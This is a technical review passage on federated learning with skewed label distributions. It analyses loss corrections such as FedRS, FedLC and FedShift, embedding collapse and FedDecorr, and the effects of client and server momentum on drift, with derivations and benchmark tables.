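To see what happens to the vectors of absent classes, Li, Song and colleagues trained one network, without federation, on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. After a single pass over the data, the distance between the two absent classes' vectors was almost zero. The gradient formula explains why. If C and D are both absent, one step changes the difference between their vectors by

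Δ(φ_C − φ_D) = −η Σ_i (p_iC − p_iD) h_i

When C scores higher than D on an example, C also has the higher probability, so it gets the stronger downward push and the gap narrows. The pushes were strong at first and had nearly vanished by the time training settled, as expected once the model gives absent classes almost no probability. Stopping local training a little earlier would therefore probably prevent little of the damage.

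The same paper also trained small networks with two-dimensional embeddings on eight, five or two of the ten handwritten digits. The fewer digits a network was trained on, the less compact its embeddings of those digits were. This is a judgement from plots, without a measured score.

After 400 rounds of a federated run with five clients, the FedLC paper compared accuracy before and after local training. Local training raised accuracy on a client's common classes, lowered it on rare ones, and reduced it almost to zero on absent ones. Pushing a class's classifier vector away is enough to stop the model from predicting that class, so the drop doesn't prove that the embeddings had stopped distinguishing the absent classes. The paper also plotted test embeddings from a client with 2,608 training images of one class, 448 of another and none of a third. After ordinary local training, the rare and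 absent classes were mixed together in the plot.

### FedRS, FedLC and FedShift

Three methods from 2021 to 2023, aimed at correcting the pulls and pushes, change the softmax that clients use in local training. The server still averages the models as in FedAvg.

Restricted softmax, or FedRS, came first. It multiplies the scores of absent classes by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 (the original symbol is α):

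p_c = exp(a_c φ_c · h) / Σ_j exp(a_j φ_j · h), with a_c = 1 for classes the client has and a_c = ρ for the others

The push on an absent class's vector then becomes ρp_ic h_i. With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and with ρ = 0 the client leaves the vector unchanged. In the batch above, ρ = 0.5 would halve the push on φ_C but leave φ_B with the same unfavourable balance, because the client has one B example. FedRS also requires each client to know which classes exist elsewhere. *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets* (2025) points out that it therefore can't be used when clients keep their label sets private.

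Li, Song and colleagues, some of whom had developed FedRS, tested it on eight combinations of dataset and network in which clients lacked some classes. FedRS was more accurate than FedAvg on all eight, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, and averaged 66.6% accuracy compared with FedAvg's 64.0%. SCAFFOLD also averaged 66.6%.

FedLC also tries to protect classes that are rare but present. It subtracts a margin from each score, and the margin is larger for classes with fewer examples:

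ℓ = −log [exp(z_y − τn_y^(−1/4)) / Σ_c exp(z_c − τn_c^(−1/4))]

Here n_c is the client's number of examples of class c, and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. The published formula leaves the true class out of the sum in the denominator, which would give the loss no minimum, so the version here includes that class. To get a low loss on an example from a rare class, the model has to score the true class higher than it would under the ordinary softmax.

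The difference between the margins depends heavily on τ. For counts of 2,608 and 448, it is 0.077τ. Probability theory suggests a correction equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, which is 1.76 here. The two match only if τ is about 23.

FedShift, which Shen, Wang and Lv (2023), in *Federated Learning with Classifier Shift for Class Imbalance*, proposed, uses such a logarithm directly. During local training, client k adds

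s_k(c) = ln(π_k(c)/π(c))

to the score of class c. The shift is positive for classes that are more common on the client than in the pooled data. After training, the model is used without it.

Suppose P(x|c), the distribution of inputs within a class, is the same on every client. By Bayes' theorem, the best shifted scores for client k are then ln P(x|c) + ln π_k(c), up to a constant. Subtracting the shift leaves ln P(x|c) + ln π(c), which are the best scores for the pooled data. The same model can therefore be locally optimal for different clients.

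In the nine-A batch, if the pooled data are balanced, the shifts turn the equal probabilities of 1/3 into 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. One step then changes φ_A by 0.9η(h_A − h_B) and φ_B by 0.9η(h_B − h_A), so the single B now has as much influence as the nine As together. A client with one A and nine Bs would make the same changes, so label skew no longer makes the two clients' first classifier updates conflict.

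In practice, a client with one image of B can learn very little about what other images of B look like. The argument also assumes a model flexible enough to reach the ideal scores, and it fails for absent classes because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Shen and colleagues have clients smooth their class counts to avoid this, but an absent class still gets almost no gradient.

FedLC has much the same problem. As n_c approaches zero, the margin grows without limit and the class drops out of the softmax. The client then stops pushing φ_C but keeps changing its encoder. The embedding gradient no longer contains φ_C, so nothing keeps the encoder from moving images of A or B towards φ_C. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) notes that the vectors of absent classes can become too stale under a similar correction, and mixes the corrected softmax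 with the ordinary one.

### How well the corrections work

In its first reported results, with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, FedLC reached 54.6% accuracy at α = 0.05, compared with 37.6% for FedAvg, and 73.0% at α = 0.5, compared with 60.2%. Much of this advantage may have come from faster early learning. In the FedLC paper's test of training length at α = 0.5, the gain was 16.2 points with one local pass over the data per round, but 1.4 points with 20 passes.

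FedShift's gains were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and α = 0.1, it reached 83.5% accuracy where FedAvg reached 78.9%, and it matched FedAvg's final accuracy in 23 rounds instead of 100. Weighting rare classes more heavily in the loss, a common remedy for imbalance, reached only 63.2%. At α = 0.5, FedShift and FedAvg both reached 91.3%, and SCAFFOLD reached 92.2%. SCAFFOLD also slightly outperformed FedShift, 64.9% to 64.7%, when ten of 50 clients took part in each round.

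In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) later tested FedRS and FedLC in the same setup. All ten clients took part in every round and made ten passes over their local data. The paper's own method, FedVLS, adds two terms to a calibrated loss. The table below gives accuracy on each dataset in per cent.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedRS | FedLC | FedVLS |
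|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 62.9 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.05 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 45.2 |

FedRS and FedLC now help by at most a point or two, and at α = 0.05 FedLC falls below FedAvg on both CIFAR datasets. The results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, FedRS beat FedAvg by 11.5 points with a ResNet32 but trailed it by 1.1 with a ResNet18.

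Guo and colleagues attribute FedLC's decline to absent classes, and their ablation supports this. One of the two added terms penalises a client for shifting the relative probabilities of its absent classes away from the broadcast model's. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, adding only that term to the calibrated loss raised accuracy from 57.3% to 71.5%. When classes are equally common in the pooled data, the calibration formula in their paper is equivalent to FedShift's, so FedShift probably has the same weakness, although they didn't test it by name.

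Absent classes can't fully explain why FedLC sometimes does worse than FedAvg. When each CIFAR-10 client held at most two of the ten classes, FedLC scored 55.1% and FedAvg 44.6%. In similar splits of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, however, FedLC scored 1.6 and 4.0 points lower than FedAvg.

Park and colleagues go further and replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, with probability q_c = 1/(1 + exp(−φ_c · h)). This removes the shared denominator, so a change in one class's score no longer alters the gradients of the others. The imbalance between pulls and pushes remains, although they state that it disappears. Their gradient for φ_c is Σ_i (q_ic − 1[y_i = c])h_i, so an absent class still gets only pushes. In the nine-A batch, with every q_c at 1/2, φ_B would get a push of 4.5h_A against a pull of 0.5h_B, a worse ratio than under the softmax.

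On CIFAR-100 with extreme label skew, the separate classifiers still kept 95.4% of their accuracy on IID data, while a softmax classifier kept 56.3%. Both used a frozen encoder, so the embeddings could not drift and the whole difference came from the classifier.

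## Loss of dimensions and merging of rare classes in the embedding space

When clients train the encoder as well as the classifier, skewed labels can leave embeddings varying in only a few directions and can cause rare classes to merge. Researchers use "collapse" for both of these changes and for a third pattern that usually helps a classifier.

| Term | What happens | Typical setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
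| Neural collapse | Embeddings gather at their class means, which form a simplex ETF | Long training on balanced data | Usually good for the classes in training |
| Minority collapse | Classifier vectors or mean embeddings of rare classes merge | Long training on very imbalanced data | The model cannot tell the rare classes apart |
| Dimensional collapse | Embeddings vary in far fewer directions than the space has | Clients with few classes, among others | Harmful if some classes need the lost directions |

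*Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) uses "collapse" in another sense. It studies a fine-tuning method that adds small low-rank matrices to a model, and "rank collapse" means that the global update concentrates in the ranks that all clients share. This describes weight updates and does not necessarily mean that embeddings lose dimensions.

### Neural collapse

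Papyan, Han and Donoho reported neural collapse in 2020, in networks that they kept training on balanced data after the training error had reached zero. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, list its four properties:

- The embeddings of each class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, form a simplex ETF.
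- Each classifier vector points the same way as its class mean.
- The model assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

In a simplex ETF of C vectors, every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), so three vectors are 120 degrees apart and ten are about 96 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so they span only C − 1 directions. At full neural collapse, a ten-class network with 512-dimensional embeddings would therefore use nine directions. Nine are enough to separate the ten classes, so a low number of directions is not in itself a fault.

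Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, use a result of Papyan and colleagues to explain why this arrangement helps. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shifts each embedding away from its class mean, the error rate for small σ behaves like exp(−b/σ²). Among class means of length at most 1, the simplex ETF gives the largest possible b, which is C/(4(C − 1)). Reaching this value also requires each classifier vector to point in the same direction as its class mean. If they all deviate by an angle θ, b is at most cos²θ times that value, so at 30 degrees it falls by at least a quarter.

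Neural collapse can be harmful on a client with few classes. A simplex ETF of two vectors is a pair of opposites, so neural collapse on a client with two classes would put all its training embeddings on one line. *Federated Representation Learning in the Under-Parameterized Regime* (2024) notes that local neural collapse can occur when clients train for a long time and the model is flexible enough. The client can still separate its own two classes perfectly, but other clients' classes may need the directions it no longer uses. Neural collapse describes only the training examples, so how far images from those other classes would also fall onto the line has to be measured.

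### Fewer directions as skew increases

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, measured the loss of directions. They divided CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, among ten clients at α = 0.01, 0.05, 0.25 and infinity, where infinity means an even division. They then trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, with FedAvg. For each of the four global models they computed the covariance of the N test images' embeddings:

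Σ = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ

The singular values of this matrix are the variances of the embeddings along its principal directions. If many are close to zero, the embeddings have lost dimensions.

Shi and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the 100 largest values, a sensible number because a simplex ETF of 100 classes needs 99 directions. With evenly divided data, almost all the values lay above a cut-off of −2 on the log scale. Each reduction in α left fewer values above the cut-off. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the same trend appeared with two residual networks, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and under FedProx.

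The local models of all ten clients showed the same pattern before averaging. Shi and colleagues conclude that the global model's collapse comes from these local models. The spectra alone can't establish this, because skew might affect local training and averaging separately.

### How few classes could leave few directions

Their theoretical explanation concerns one client, k, which trains a linear network. The encoder is a product of L weight matrices, Π = W_L…W_1, so that h = Πx. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The i-th singular value of Π then changes at the rate

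dσ_i/dt = n_k L σ_i^(2−2/L) √(σ_i^(2/L) + M) · u_iᵀ G(t) v_i

Here u_i is a left singular vector of the classifier matrix, v_i is a right singular vector of Π, and M is a constant. The class proportions enter through

G(t) = Σ_c π_k(c) (e_c − p̄_c) x̄_cᵀ

where e_c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere, p̄_c is the mean probability vector that the model gives to examples of class c, and x̄_c is their mean input. The argument then has four steps.

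1. Each class contributes one matrix of rank one to G(t), in proportion to its share of the client's data. If a few classes dominate, G(t) is close to a low-rank matrix.
2. The vectors u_i are orthogonal to one another, and so are the v_i. The product u_iᵀG(t)v_i can therefore be large for only a few values of i.
3. Only those few singular values of Π grow much.
4. The covariance of the embeddings is Π Cov(x) Πᵀ, so embeddings vary little in the directions that did not grow.

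The batch of nine As, one B and no C from the previous section shows the size of the effect. If the mean inputs of the three classes are orthogonal with length 1, and the model gives every class a probability of 1/3, then G(t) has singular values of 0.33, 0.33 and 0 with balanced data. With the skewed batch they are 0.74, 0.07 and 0, so the update in the second direction is about a tenth as large as in the first.

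The derivation has a gap in its last step, which replaces the class average of the product of probabilities and inputs with the product of their averages. The two are equal if the model gives all examples of a class the same probabilities, which is roughly true early in training. Later, one class can contribute more than one direction, so G(t) as defined only approximates the matrix that drives the singular values.

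Other assumptions also limit the result. Real encoders have nonlinear layers, and the clients in the experiments used finite steps with momentum. The theorem also requires the singular vectors of the encoder and the classifier to stay aligned throughout training, which Shi and colleagues checked only on a three-layer linear network for handwritten digits. Finally, it requires W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring encoder layers at the start of training. Because this condition is quadratic in the weights, averaging several models can break it even when every client's model meets it, so the theorem may not apply to a client that starts from an averaged model.

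With two or more encoder layers, the factor σ_i^(2−2/L) makes large singular values grow faster even on balanced data. Training partly offsets the effect of class skew. As a client learns its common classes, e_c − p̄_c shrinks for them, so its rare classes gain relative weight in G(t), but classes absent from its data never do.

*Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (2025) applies the same argument to networks for graph data. It too removes the nonlinear activations first, so the main limitation remains.

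### FedDecorr: a penalty on correlated coordinates

FedDecorr, the remedy in the same paper, discourages the coordinates of the embedding from varying together. For each batch, a client rescales every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, computes the d × d correlation matrix K, and adds a penalty to its loss:

loss = cross-entropy + β‖K‖_F²/d²

The squared Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of K, and d is the embedding dimension. Shi and colleagues recommend β = 0.1.

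The penalty works because ‖K‖_F² measures how unequal the singular values λ_i of K are. Every diagonal entry of a correlation matrix is 1, so the singular values sum to d and their mean is 1. The sum of their squares is ‖K‖_F². Hence

Σ_i (λ_i − 1)² = Σ_i λ_i² − 2d + d = ‖K‖_F² − d

If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, their correlation matrix has singular values of 1.9 and 0.1, and both sides of the equation equal 1.62. With no correlation, both singular values are 1 and the spread is zero. A client can therefore penalise the spread without computing singular values.

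The identity applies to correlations, but the plots of collapse show covariances. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.0001 incur no extra penalty, even though the embeddings barely vary along one of them. In practice, FedDecorr did raise the small singular values of the covariance matrix, in both the clients' models and the global models. Because FedDecorr acts only during local training, its effect on the global models is better evidence than the matching trends that global models inherit collapse from the clients' models.

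The penalty also conflicts with neural collapse, but only mildly. At full neural collapse, K has rank at most C − 1, so ‖K‖_F²/d² is at least 1/(C − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes. This ratio reaches 1 when all coordinates are perfectly correlated. FedDecorr therefore penalizes a collapse onto one line much more strongly than a simplex ETF of all ten classes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for MobileNetV2, with ten clients unless stated.

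| Dataset and split | FedAvg | FedAvg with FedDecorr |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even division | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10, three classes per client | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.05 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.05 | 35.0 | 40.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.05, 100 clients | 21.5 | 30.6 |

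FedDecorr helps in every skewed setting here and adds little training time. A round on CIFAR-10 took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for FedAvg and 12.1 for FedProx. Unlike FedLC's gain, FedDecorr's also persisted under longer local training. On Tiny-ImageNet at α = 0.05, it stayed between 4.2 and 5.7 points with one to 20 local passes per round.

It is less clear whether the gains come from undoing the effect of skew. FedDecorr added about two points on Tiny-ImageNet even when the data was evenly divided. Clients with two classes should suffer a worse collapse than clients with three, yet they gained far less. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, the gain was also larger for a ResNet18 with 512-dimensional embeddings (5.0 points) than for a ResNet32 with 64-dimensional embeddings (1.5 points). Shi and colleagues suggest this is because wider embeddings have more dimensions to lose.

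Two older penalties that act on the covariance matrix reduced accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at α = 0.05, to 32.9% and 32.0%. Shi and colleagues suspect that instability is the cause. A network can also lower its covariances by shrinking all its embeddings, but FedDecorr's rescaling prevents this.

### When rare classes merge

The unconstrained feature model gives a more precise theory of minority collapse. It treats each training example's embedding as a free variable, as if the encoder could map any example to any point, so the problem involves only the labels, the embeddings and the classifier. Fang, He and colleagues limited the average squared lengths of the embeddings and classifier vectors. They proved that on balanced data the best solution is a simplex ETF, and that rare classes' classifier vectors become identical once the imbalance is large enough.

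Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a version with penalties in place of limits:

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖φ_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

Here ℓ_i is the cross-entropy of example i, b holds the bias terms, and N is the number of examples. The embedding must have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. In the two-size case, k_A classes have n_A examples each and k_B rarer ones have n_B each, with at least two classes of each size. With λ_Z = √(λ_W λ_H), the rare classes merge when

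λ_Z > √n_B / N

This threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model gives two rare classes the same scores, and we change the matrix of scores for all examples by a small amount ε in the direction that separates the two classes. The average loss falls by about ε√n_B/N, because only their 2n_B examples benefit. Changing the embeddings and classifier vectors to produce the new scores adds at least ελ_Z to the penalty. If λ_Z exceeds √n_B/N, separating the classes raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss.

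For example, five classes with 500 images each and five with 100 give N = 3,000 and a threshold of 10/3,000, or 0.0033. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet18 on such a subset of CIFAR-10 for 2,000 passes, and its rare classes merged at the predicted value. They then fixed λ_Z at 0.005 and n_B at 100 while adding images of the common classes. The formula predicts merging from n_A = 300, only three times the size of a rare class, and the result again matched. The rare classes lost no images, but the added common images reduced their weight in the average loss.

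The model was less accurate about what happens under stronger regularisation. It predicts that all ten classes collapse together at λ_Z = √n_A/N, about 0.0075 in the first experiment, but the network reached that state by 0.0069. (The paper prints both values ten times too large.)

These experiments added an explicit penalty on the embeddings, which ordinary training lacks, so a ratio of three is not a general threshold. Fang, He and colleagues also tested a more ordinary setup, training a VGG13 network with standard weight decay on seven CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 images each and three smaller classes. The average cosine between the rare classes' classifier vectors rose to 1 at a finite imbalance close to the predicted one. Momentum could change how quickly a network reaches such a state, but the threshold is a property of the minimum itself. Some federated methods prevent the classifier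 vectors from merging by fixing them as a simplex ETF from the start.

Hong and Ling also prove that the effect of imbalance fades as all classes grow in proportion. The theorem keeps Nλ_Z constant, so regularisation has to weaken as the data grow. If λ_Z stays fixed, more data has the opposite effect, because √n_B/N falls. This happens because their penalty sums over embeddings while their loss is an average. If the embedding penalty is an average too, the condition for merging becomes

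√(λ_W λ_H) > √(n_B/N)

and only the rare class's share of the data matters.

Suppose one client has the ten classes above and a second has the same classes with the common and rare ones swapped. Each rare class makes up 3.3% of its client's data, so the rare classes merge locally when √(λ_W λ_H) exceeds 0.18. In the pooled data, every class has a 10% share and the threshold is 0.32. Between these two thresholds, each client would merge its five rare classes if it trained to the minimum, although no class is rare in the pooled data.

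### What averaging does to collapsed models

None of these theorems includes the server's averaging. In the global model, the difference between two classes' classifier vectors is the weighted average of their differences on the clients. The two classes therefore stay merged if every client has merged them, but if only some clients have, the difference usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. Minority collapse should therefore persist through averaging more reliably when the same classes are rare on every client than when different clients lack different classes.

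The averaged model does not necessarily lose the dimensions that individual clients lose, either. If one client's linear encoder keeps only the first coordinate of its input and another's keeps only the second, the averaged encoder keeps both at half strength. For the loss to carry over to the averaged model as Shi and colleagues describe, there must be a further condition, such as directions that are weak on every client or contributions that cancel.

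*FedCC* (2026) attributes the poor results of averaging client models to misalignment between their embedding spaces. In its plots for CIFAR-10 with one class per client, local embeddings lie along class-specific axes, and the global model separates the classes poorly. But the plots are weak evidence about loss of dimensions, because the method first rescales the principal directions to equal variance. FedCC combines the clients' predictions instead of averaging their parameters.

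Direct measurements suggest that averaging undoes some of the clients' neural collapse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, compared embeddings just before and after averaging. Averaging increased the variance within each class, especially in deeper layers, and reduced the variance between classes. It also worsened the match between embeddings and classifier. Their clients differed in image style, such as drawings versus photographs, so the effect may be larger or smaller under label skew.

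*Understanding Head Geometry and Dynamics in Federated Regression* (Ma and Obuchi, 2026) gives the closest theory of repeated averaging. It applies the unconstrained feature model to clients that predict several numbers instead of a class. Each client keeps its own encoder, and the server averages only the last linear layer, W. A client's best W is unique only up to a rotation of the embedding space, so the theory tracks the matrix WWᵀ, which rotations leave unchanged. It assumes that each client returns whichever of its best W matrices is closest to the W the server broadcast.

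Under these conditions, WWᵀ converges over the rounds to the Bures–Wasserstein barycentre, a type of average, of the clients' own optimal matrices. This limit is no larger in any direction than the matrix from central training, and it is smaller in at least one direction unless all clients have the same target means and covariances. Part of the shortfall comes from differences in target means, and the rest comes from differences in covariances, which affect both the clients' solutions and the averaging of their layers.

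The effect appears in a small example with two equal clients, two uncorrelated outputs, equal target means and both penalties set to 0.1. The output variances are 4 and 0.25 on the first client and 0.25 and 4 on the second. The diagonal of WWᵀ is then (1.9, 0.4) on the first client and (0.4, 1.9) on the second. Repeated averaging leads to (1.01, 1.01), while central training gives (1.36, 1.36). Averaging restores the balance between the outputs, but the values are about a quarter smaller than with central training.

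The prediction fits trained networks well when clients train for a very long time. On ten regression datasets, with 4,000 local passes in each of eight rounds, the median error in WWᵀ was 1.6%. A weak FedProx-style penalty on W reduced it to 0.03%. Rotation mismatches between clients raised the training objective. In six of the datasets, rotating the clients' layers into agreement before the first averaging lowered the objective by a median of 4.6% to 23.7%, depending on the dataset and on how the encoders started.

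This supports shrinkage under averaging, but it can't show whether collapse persists. The theory requires every client's optimal WWᵀ to have full rank, which excludes a client that has already lost a direction. It also doesn't cover classification or embeddings of unseen inputs. When Ma and Obuchi averaged whole models on the five tabular datasets, runs with 4,000 local passes again ended close to the predicted limit. With 400 passes, 73% of the runs ended closer in direction to the result of central training. Clients in Shi and colleagues' experiments made ten passes per round.

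## What momentum adds to client drift

The theories of collapse in the previous section leave out the optimiser, but many federated clients train with momentum. Each client can keep its own momentum buffer, the server can keep one, or the server can send every client a shared direction to mix into its local steps. These choices have very different effects on drift.

### How a client's buffer weights its batches

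Suppose a client starts a round with an empty buffer, and let g_j be the gradient on its j-th batch. At step j this gradient moves the model by −ηg_j. A fraction μ of it is still in the buffer at the next step and moves the model by −ημg_j, then by −ημ²g_j, and so on. After e steps, batch j has contributed

−ηg_j (1 + μ + … + μ^(e−j)) = −ηg_j (1 − μ^(e+1−j))/(1 − μ)

Fang and colleagues state this for the classifier vectors in their Theorem 3, though the −j is missing from the last line of the printed proof. Summing over batches gives the local updates u_c that appear in the embedding gradient, so the same weights affect how strongly a client's classifier pulls on its embeddings.

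With μ = 0.9 and ten steps, the first batch has a weight of 6.5 and the last a weight of 1. The weights add up to 41.4, compared with 10 for plain gradient descent. The first five batches account for 68% of the total instead of half.

Fang and colleagues conclude that drift grows when a client trains with momentum. This is generally true at the same learning rate, but the comparison is unfair because momentum usually needs a smaller rate. When the gradient is steady, a full buffer makes steps about 1/(1 − μ) times longer, or 10 times longer at μ = 0.9. With a tenth of the learning rate to compensate, ten steps move the client only as far as 4.1 steps of plain gradient descent, because the buffer starts empty and takes time to fill. Over 100 steps, the client moves as far as 91 plain steps, so the difference is relatively small.

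Momentum mainly changes how far a client's model moves, and therefore where the client computes its later gradients. It doesn't by itself favour the client's common classes. If the client draws its batches at random, they all have the same class mix on average, and momentum's weights scale the label term by the same factor as the part of the gradient that all clients share.

The one-parameter example from earlier shows how much depends on the learning rate. Its two clients have losses ½(w − 3)² and (3/2)(w + 1)², and the pooled optimum is w = 0. Both clients start at this optimum and take ten steps.

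| Local optimiser | η | Client 1 | Client 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.1 | 1.95 | −0.97 | 0.49 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.77 | −0.45 | 2.16 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.14 | −0.95 | 0.09 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.041 | 1.03 | −0.73 | 0.15 |

At the same learning rate, momentum more than quadruples the error of the average, and client 1 overshoots its own optimum of 3. With momentum at a tenth of that rate, the error is only 0.09. In the last row, plain gradient descent has the same total weight as momentum in the row above, and its error is slightly larger, so momentum's extra weight on early batches did no harm here. One possible reason is that clients compute their early gradients near the broadcast model, where the gaps between clients nearly cancel. A real network may behave differently, but the example shows that a comparison at one learning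 rate can't establish that momentum amplifies drift.

### SMoFi: averaging the buffers at every step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SMoFi*, plotted accuracy with and without local momentum on moderately and extremely skewed data. Momentum slowed early learning, especially on the more skewed data, but led to higher final accuracy. They attribute the slow start to clients getting closer to their own optima and so sending back more divergent updates. However, step size could produce a similar pattern, and their explanation doesn't account for the higher final accuracy.

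SMoFi keeps momentum but gives all clients the same history. If m̄ is the average of the clients' buffers after the previous step, client k computes

m_k ← μm̄ + g_k, then w_k ← w_k − ηm_k

The shared term μm̄ cancels when we subtract one client's update from another's, so their models move apart by η(g_1 − g_2) per step, just as they would without momentum. The average model still gets the full benefit of the buffer. Over ten steps at μ = 0.9, a steady gradient that the clients share has a total weight of 41.4, while a steady difference between their gradients has a total weight of 10.

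In ordinary federated learning, clients would have to exchange momentum buffers after every local step, but local steps are meant to let clients communicate less often. SMoFi instead uses split learning, which cuts the network in two. A client runs the first few layers and sends their outputs to the server at every step. The server keeps a separate copy of the remaining layers for each client, updates it, and returns the gradient the client needs for its own layers. Since the server already holds the optimisers for all these copies, it can average their buffers without further communication. The buffers for the clients' own layers stay separate.

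Clients with less data finish a round early. The server keeps their last buffers in the average but slowly reduces their weight. Ten steps after a client finishes, the weight of its buffer is down to 0.79.

Yang and colleagues tested SMoFi at α = 0.2, with a fifth of the clients active in each round. The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the number of rounds needed to reach 90% of FedAvg's best accuracy.

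| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2 (258) | 48.1 (183) | 33.4 (161) |
| FedAvgM: momentum on the server | 79.2 (190) | 50.3 (126) | 33.6 (57) |
| FedNAG: local momentum with periodic averaging of buffers | 78.2 (170) | 48.3 (198) | 30.9 (335) |
| SMoFi | 81.8 (56) | 53.8 (64) | 39.7 (16) |

SMoFi also uses momentum on the server, so FedAvgM is the fairer baseline. SMoFi beats it by 2.6 to about 6 points. FedNAG's weaker results suggest that averaging the momentum buffers occasionally is not enough, although FedNAG also uses a different form of momentum.

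Fewer rounds did not always mean less time. On CIFAR-10, SMoFi reached the target in 29.0 hours, compared with 28.6 hours for a simpler split-learning method that averaged the server's copies after each pass over the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, SMoFi took 23.0 hours and the simpler method took 58.6.

### Momentum on the server

FedAvgM, which Hsu and colleagues proposed, leaves local training alone. Let Δ_t be the average movement of the clients' models in round t. The server computes

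M_t = μM_(t−1) + Δ_t, then w_t = w_(t−1) + M_t

Server momentum can't reduce drift within a round, but it can smooth out differences between rounds. When only a few clients take part, their combined label mix usually differs from the full pool's, so Δ_t favours the classes those clients hold. If the server picks clients independently each round and the model changes slowly, a full momentum buffer has the same relative sampling noise as a plain average over (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) rounds, which is 19 rounds for μ = 0.9. Momentum doesn't average out a bias that recurs in every round, and global class imbalance can cause one.

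*Communication-Efficient Federated Learning with Accelerated Client Gradient* (Kim, Kim and Han) proposed FedACG, which also uses the server's momentum in local training. The server broadcasts w_(t−1) + μM_(t−1), the point where momentum alone would move the global model. Clients start training from that point, with a FedProx-style penalty for moving away from it, so they compute their gradients closer to the next global model. The method needs no extra communication because the server still sends a single model.

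With 100 clients, five active per round and α = 0.3, FedACG reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 85.5% for FedAvgM and 82.5% for FedAvg. On CIFAR-100, FedACG reached 62.5%, FedAvgM 53.3% and FedAvg 47.8%. The penalty alone probably explains little of FedACG's lead, since FedProx stayed within half a point of FedAvg on both datasets.

The gain from ordinary server momentum may depend on how well the baseline is tuned. *FedAdamom* (2026) used the same α, number of clients and participation rate, but searched for good settings for every method. FedAvg reached 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and 53.4% on CIFAR-100, while FedAvgM reached 87.5% and 54.1%. These are the best accuracies in each run, whereas Kim and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed round, so part of the difference between the two papers' results may come from the measurement. The paper's own method, which gives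 every parameter its own decay rate on the server and uses less momentum where recent updates have been large, reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 57.6% on CIFAR-100.

### FedCM: a shared direction in every local step

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedCM*, went further and changed each local step. The server broadcasts a direction d_t with the model, and client k moves along a mixture of d_t and its own gradient:

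w_k ← w_k − η(ag_k + (1 − a)d_t)

With a = 0.1, nine tenths of the mixture is the direction of the previous round, which is the same for every client. The server then averages the clients' movements and divides by −ηE to get the next direction. If ḡ_t is the average gradient over all clients and steps in round t, this gives

d_(t+1) = aḡ_t + (1 − a)d_t

So d_t is a running average of gradients from past rounds, including those from clients that are now inactive. The weights sum to one once training is under way, so a steady gradient doesn't lengthen the steps the way it does with an ordinary momentum buffer. Unlike in SCAFFOLD, clients store nothing between rounds. Kim and colleagues calculate that sending d_t adds 50% to the communication in each round.

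FedCM reduces drift because only the ag_k part of the step differs between clients. With a = 0.1, their first local steps diverge a tenth as much as in FedAvg. If training settles, d_t must be zero, because otherwise the global model would still be moving. Clients then step along ag_k alone, as they would in FedAvg with a learning rate of aη. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1 and ten local steps per round, FedAvg settles at 0.61 and FedCM with a = 0.1 settles at 0.07. FedAvg with a tenth of the learning rate would also settle at 0.07, but more slowly, because it lacks the shared direction that makes up for FedCM's small local steps.

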